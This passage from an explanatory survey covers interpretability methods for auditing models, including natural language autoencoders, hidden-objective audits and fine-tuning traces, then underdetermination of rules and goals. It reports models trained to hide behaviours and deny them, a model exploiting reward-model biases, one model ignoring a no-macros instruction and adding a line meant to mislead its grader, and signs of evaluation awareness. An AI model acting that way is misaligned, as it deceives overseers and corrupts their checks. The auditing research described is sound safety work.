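Denamganaï used a stricter test. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed from it in only one or two details. Another language model tried to pick the true one. Its results were put on a scale where 0% is the score with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is perfect. It scored 12% for one studied model and about 25% for another when it read the verbaliser's texts, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves.

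Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which a reader cannot tell from the conversation. A probe could find this information in the activations, but the hint never appeared in the verbaliser's texts.

Some of these faults are fixable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the texts substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague.

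Bazzani and Mossing also found a case where translation makes knowledge more explicit. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Its activations contained clues to the writer's background that it couldn't use when asked directly.

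### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The chocolate-loving model that Gurnee and colleagues examined with the Jacobian lens comes from a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and others. The model's training data included documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them. To win, an auditor must find out why the model behaves so oddly, not just list its habits.

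*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that attempted this task in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the task with a different agent in 2026, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the success rates.

| Audit | What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Conversation, interpretability tools and training data | 13% |
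| 2025, pooling many runs | The same | 42% |
| 2026 | Conversation and other interpretability tools | Under 3% |
| 2026 | A natural language autoencoder, without training data | 12% to 15% |

The agents and their instructions differed, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Those two rows show a clear improvement, although the agent still failed in most attempts.

In a typical success, the agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found references to "known reward model biases" in the verbaliser's texts. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the odd habits it had found to their common purpose, which distinguishes extracting a goal from extracting a list of rules. It did not help the agent find significantly more of these habits.

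One reason for caution is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model. Its weights therefore contained traces of the invented paper, and some of what it wrote may have come from those traces rather than from the activations. Another is that the results depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

Investigators may also do well without looking inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. An agent that could only converse with the models identified about 37% of the behaviours. With tools that automatically generated a wide variety of prompts, it identified more than 50%. Activation oracles were the best of the tools that used a model's internals, but they did not match the prompt-generating tools. In some cases they still made a large difference, raising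 the success rate from 0% to 88% for one version of the model that opposed AI regulation.

Anthropic also uses natural language autoencoders on models it plans to release, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. During training, Claude Mythos Preview ignored an instruction not to use macros in a program and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The verbaliser's texts described the added line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. For 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, the texts suggested that Opus 4.6 knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between the two settings, but say it might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

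### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Models with planted secrets may be easier to read than ordinary ones. Researchers usually plant a secret by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 models fine-tuned this way and their originals on the same random web pages, unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the differences between each pair's activations for the first five tokens.

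This average contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered unrelated requests with baking instructions. An AI agent that received such results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

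Minder and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. If every example is about cake, a model can improve by representing cake all the time. They found that the much broader training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training examples removed most of the trace they left, although some models then learned the false facts less well.

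A method may succeed on a test model by detecting a constant signal that a naturally acquired goal would not produce. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary conversations for 90% of the fine-tuning examples in their models with secret words, but the models still learned their secrets from examples made for that purpose. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) deliberately used the differences between a model and its original, and recovered the secret word for most models of this type. This approach requires a version of the model from before it acquired the goal.

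### Concepts that have no word

A verbaliser can only use existing words or combinations of them. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a useful test case because it plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people do not have.

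Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it considered worse. They looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a worse one. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. The direction then stands for something that the better plan has more of.

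The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two further tests. Another AI system had to improve at relevant positions after seeing examples of the concept. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in those of human experts.

In one example, most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, a description that also fits many bad moves, but they say that such labels oversimplify.

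The researchers therefore taught the concepts without naming them. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions with the same concept, and then tried new ones. Afterwards they tended to choose AlphaZero's moves more often. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.

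If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they gained something closer to Ryle's knowing how than to a statement. They could apply a concept to new positions, but could pass it on only by showing more examples. A planning program could not use what they had learned. It could use the direction v to measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, but only with access to AlphaZero's network. A possible compromise is to give the concept a new name and define it by the direction and a set of examples.

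### Putting an agent's plan into words

Some agents plan by running a learned world model forward, but the predicted states are lists of numbers. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) trained a translator called Somniloquy for such an agent. Their motivating example is a household robot that might carry red wine across a new carpet. The owner would want to know the route before the robot set off, but "I will bring the wine" leaves out what the robot expects to happen on the way.

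The translator learned from a "narrator", a program that used the simulator's true state to describe each sequence of events in words. Once trained, the translator described the agent's plans up to 16 steps ahead without access to that state. Barker and Leonetti then let the agent carry out each plan and compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. The two matched closely in a simple survival game and somewhat less closely in a realistic simulated kitchen.

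Investigators can check these translations against later events, which they cannot do with natural language autoencoders. But if the robot predicts a clear hallway and then hits a chair, Barker and Leonetti cannot tell whether the fault is in the translation or in the world model.

The researchers also used the translation to set goals. They rewarded an agent when the translation of its imagined future contained a phrase such as "go to the red key". The agent practised only inside its world model, but in the real environment it reached each of the four tested goals every time.

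The translator's main limitation is its vocabulary. It can only use words that the designers gave the narrator, so it cannot mention anything they left out. If they forgot to include carpets, the robot's owner would not hear about the carpet. The translation also describes only what the agent expects to do and see, not why it chose that plan.

### What the text leaves out

A short text inevitably loses some of the information in an activation. The verbaliser produces texts of at most about 500 tokens, which can carry at most about 8,300 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An activation of 4,000 16-bit numbers takes up 64,000 bits. Much of this may be noise or unimportant detail, so which information is lost matters more than how much.

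The reconstruction error gives most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what affects behaviour most. In principle, an autoencoder for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain 90% of the variance while completely leaving out the J-space, which has a large effect on the model's reasoning.

Bazzani and Mossing found signs of such a mismatch. They had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems without writing steps, and checked whether the verbaliser's texts named a plausible solution method. The texts improved on this measure early in training and then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving.

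Each text also covers only one position and usually one layer, so it may miss a plan that the model forms in earlier layers or spreads over several words. Bazzani and Mossing recovered more of some kinds of hidden information by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. Other information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model may be unable to describe hidden triggers that change its behaviour, even though other methods can detect them.

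Procedural knowledge is the hardest to recover this way. A verbaliser's text can show that the model is representing "rabbit", but not how the model searches for rhymes or when it starts planning them. According to Bazzani and Mossing, other researchers found that natural language autoencoders were no better than reading the conversation for predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A behavioural rule has to support such predictions, so investigators who find a possible rule in a verbaliser's text still have to test it on the model.

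## When several rules or goals fit the same network

Rules that contradict each other may all pass every test that investigators give them, a problem called underdetermination. More tests can eliminate some of these rules, but according to a well-known philosophical argument, no number of tests could eliminate all but one.

### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because the person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus":

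x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic allows the person perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Kripke is therefore asking what fact makes it true that the person means one function and not the other, rather than how we could find out which one they mean.

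Remembering a general instruction for adding does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction too. Another answer is that people mean addition if they are disposed to give the sum. But some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and a version of quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. People also make mistakes. Suppose Smith never carries, and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. If Smith's dispositions determine what "plus" means to her, then 28 is correct by her own standard.

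### Does a mechanism settle the question?

A trained network may seem easier to deal with because its weights fix its output on every input it can process, including inputs nobody has tried. An investigator who wonders whether a network computes plus or quus can run it on 68 + 57, or look for a part that responds differently to numbers of 57 or more.

Kripke rejected a similar answer for machines. Real machines break down, and whether an output is a breakdown depends on what the machine is supposed to compute. If a calculator overheats and returns 5 for large sums, we call this a fault because we take the calculator to be an adding machine, but someone who took it to be a quus machine would say it was working properly. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that a minor addition to the standard account of computing a function avoids this criticism without circularity.

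The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other replies. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. Perhaps people are similarly disposed to give the sums of enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. David Lewis argued that quus is a less natural function than plus, and so a less eligible meaning, but it is unclear whether "natural" has the same sense for mathematical functions as for physical properties. Kripke's own solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that the community accepts that someone means addition if their answers agree with everyone else's often enough.

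When extracting rules, investigators can mostly avoid the problem of very large numbers by limiting a behavioural rule to inputs the network can receive. Mistakes are harder to deal with. A network that answers 28 to 19 + 19 may be adding badly, or it may be correctly following a rule that adds without carrying. The second description is enough to predict its answers, but calling 28 a mistake requires an outside standard, such as the purpose for which people built the network.

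*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. The models it tested added almost perfectly up to the lengths they had been trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. Barman and colleagues also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, but none removed the collapse. They conclude that the models had not acquired the rule, because a system that had acquired it should get worse only gradually, if at all, as sums get longer.

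This conclusion is reasonable, but it comes from the failures and not from Kripke's argument. The sceptic could raise the same question about a model that added perfectly at every length anyone had tried.

### One choice, three explanations

Goals are harder to determine than rules because we have to work out both what the agent values and how it turns those values into actions. For example, if an agent can go through a door on the left or a door on the right and always goes left, at least three explanations fit its behavior.

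| Explanation | Value of left | Value of right | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the door with the higher value |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Takes the door with the lower value |
| Reflex | None | None | Goes left whatever is there |

Watching the agent for longer does not help, because all three explanations predict that it will go left every time.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer rewards from behaviour, has traditionally assumed that the agent is a maximiser. Even then, many rewards fit. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which ones do. For an agent that always takes action a₁, they are the rewards R that satisfy

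(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R lists the reward in each state, and P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps taking a₁. The condition therefore means that no other action leads, on average, to better states.

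A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, since every action then earns the same. In the example with two doors, the values 1 and 0 fit, and so do 100 and 99. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible while keeping the rewards small. This picks out an answer, but the behaviour provides no evidence that it is the right one.

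Joar Skalse and colleagues later studied what remains unknown about an agent's reward under different assumptions about how the agent chooses. Suppose it picks better actions more often than worse ones, according to a known formula. An investigator who knew exactly how often it took each action would learn much more about its reward, but two kinds of change to the reward would still not affect its behaviour.

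The first adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states. This is like paying a taxi driver a bonus for every street closer to the station and taking back the same amount for every street further away. Every route to the station earns the same net bonus, so the best route stays the same.

The second moves reward between possible results of the same action. Suppose a door opens half the time when a robot pushes it. The robot might get a reward of 1 for each push, or 2 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut. Both average 1 per push, so the robot behaves the same way. But if someone repairs the door so that it always opens, each push earns 2 under the second scheme and still earns 1 under the first. Two rewards that an investigator cannot tell apart in one environment may therefore lead to different behaviour in another.

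### Why simplicity does not choose

An obvious suggestion is to prefer the simplest combination of values and decision-making that fits. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that this does not work. They described an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The pair fits the agent's behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the shortest computer program that produces π.
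2. Any pair that fits can also produce π, so its description cannot be much shorter than this program.
3. A reflex needs only this program and an instruction to follow it.
4. A maximiser needs only a few more lines, which give a reward of 1 for doing what the program does and 0 for anything else. A minimiser needs the same lines with the signs reversed.
5. All three explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation could be.

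An accurate explanation will probably be longer than one that only predicts behavior. For example, if someone values their health but smokes, an accurate explanation has to include that smoking is a lapse and not something they value. Predicting the smoking doesn't require this fact, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to include it.

Investigators therefore have to assume something about how the agent makes decisions. For instance, researchers fitted utilities to language models' choices by assuming that a model tends to choose what it values more. If the models tended to choose what they valued less, the same choices would give the opposite utilities.

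Experiments can also help. If someone moves a prize from behind the left door to behind the right one, an agent that wants the prize should switch doors, while an agent with a reflex to go left should not. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, always takes the best action for its goal, and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

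Mistaken beliefs can also hide a goal. An agent that wants the prize but has not noticed that the prize moved will keep going left, just as an agent that goes left by reflex would. Arghal and colleagues mention a proof that gaps between an agent's world model and its environment limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals from its behaviour. An investigator who could read the agent's world model might find that it still places the prize on the left.

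### Matching an algorithm to a network

To use evidence from inside a network, investigators need a standard for when an algorithm describes what the network is doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define one such standard, explanatory faithfulness, which compares the algorithm's intermediate values with the network's during normal operation. Causal abstraction also compares how the two behave after interventions.

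Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs have the same relation. Two circles and two stars get the answer "yes", because each pair matches. A circle with a square and a star with a diamond also get "yes", because neither pair matches. An algorithm for this task could have three steps:

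1. Check whether the first pair matches.
2. Check whether the second pair matches.
3. Check whether the first two results are the same.

Suppose an investigator thinks that a certain group of units carries out step 1. They run the network on two circles followed by a star and a diamond, for which the answer is "no". They then copy in this group's activations from another run, in which the first pair did not match. According to the algorithm, the network should now act as if neither pair matched and answer "yes". The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. In general, a perfect match requires

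τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives all the values that result from an intervention, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting values should give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

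In a network trained on the task, researchers found no groups of units that matched the steps. They found a match after rotating the activations, that is, describing them along new directions instead of unit by unit. Switching from black and white to "mine" and "theirs" in Othello likewise revealed structure that the first description had hidden.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

This test would settle what a network is doing if only one algorithm could pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether more than one could, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

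They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that gave the right outputs on their own, then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that matched them under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

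One unit can have several interpretations that are all consistent with everything it does. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if an investigator counts it as "on" at 1 or 2, and AND if they count it as "on" only at 2.

Larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation as a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. The researchers also trained a larger network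 to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network may do the same calculation twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail. Larger models trained on richer tasks may have fewer explanations that pass every test, but researchers would have to show this.

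### When the translation does the work

Méloux and colleagues took the network's units as they were. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when investigators first re-describe the activations with a reversible map, as in the rotation above, but of any complexity. They prove that some map of this kind will then match the network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that:

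- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no layer loses any information about the input
- every layer has activations that can lead to each possible output
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because every layer still contains the whole input in some form. A powerful enough map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After a swap, it can set the activations so that the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. The match then comes mostly from the map, much as a flexible probe can compute a property that the network never computes.

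Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, a complex map matched the algorithm to a small network with random, untrained weights on more than 80% of swaps.

They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm starts by determining the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, it matched untrained models of every size on 100% of swaps, although these models could not do the task. A perfect score on this test is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

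### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to restrict the maps. Most investigators allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which Sutter and colleagues' proof does not cover. In the 410-million-weight model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance, while the most complex map was almost perfect from the start. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly, but some small networks do. One type stores a sequence by encoding each symbol in the direction of the activations and the symbol's position in their size, which a linear map would miss. This restriction also would not have helped with the XOR networks, where many explanations passed without any rotation.

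Another response is to test whether the match also holds for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complex map failed, so it had not captured a general way of handling names. A good explanation should also help predict where the network will succeed. If a child compares the relations between shapes and faces, and can tell "up" from "down", the child should also be able to do the task with arrows. Geiger and colleagues report a similar result for language models. Locating the variables that a model uses to check whether a price lies within a range can help researchers predict whether the model will still succeed when the price is in another currency. Testing on new inputs rules out many bad explanations, but like fidelity on sampled inputs, it cannot rule out a rival that differs only on untested inputs.

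A third response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Some explanations of networks may be equivalent in this way, but many are not. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These always give the same answer in normal operation, but their intermediate steps differ, so they predict different results if someone disables the part responsible for one of those steps.

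This suggests judging explanations by their intended use. Either version of XOR is enough for someone who only needs to predict the output, but someone who wants to edit the network needs the version that correctly predicts the effect of the edit.

Geiger and colleagues take a similar view. They describe a circuit for the task with two pairs in which one part checks the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but an investigator can define "the second pair matches" as "these two parts agree" and control this variable with a sufficiently complicated intervention. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the three-step algorithm, but not that the algorithm explains much about the circuit. For instance, the algorithm would give little reason to expect the circuit to work on arrows.

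### What looking inside can settle

Looking inside a network is most useful when the rival explanations involve different causes. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs, which may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat". An investigator can remove information about ears from the activations and see whether the answers change.

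Similarly, an investigator may be able to tell whether the agent that always goes left has only a reflex. Suppose one part of the agent stores 1 for the left door and 0 for the right, and another part picks the door with the higher number. Swapping the numbers would then send the agent right, as in the retargeting test. An agent with only a reflex would have no such numbers to swap.

This would not distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser. The numbers could measure how much the agent values each door, in which case it picks the one it values more, or how much it dislikes each door, in which case it picks the one it dislikes more. Any change to the numbers has the same effect on either reading, so the difference does not matter for predicting or redirecting the agent, but it does matter to someone who wants to give the agent what it values. They might check whether high numbers also lead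 the agent to repeat or avoid what it has just done, although a sceptic could read that evidence the opposite way too.

Inspecting a network's internals also does not determine what counts as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as if they matched. The network may be following that algorithm with one mistake, or following a slightly different algorithm perfectly. This is the plus and quus problem again, even though the investigator can inspect every weight and has already found the exception.

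Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for calling an answer that departs from the simpler algorithm a mistake. The simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do on new tasks, or a larger system that contains the network may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. If neither applies, an investigator can still write down the general rule and the exception, and a planning program can use both whether or not the exception counts as a mistake.
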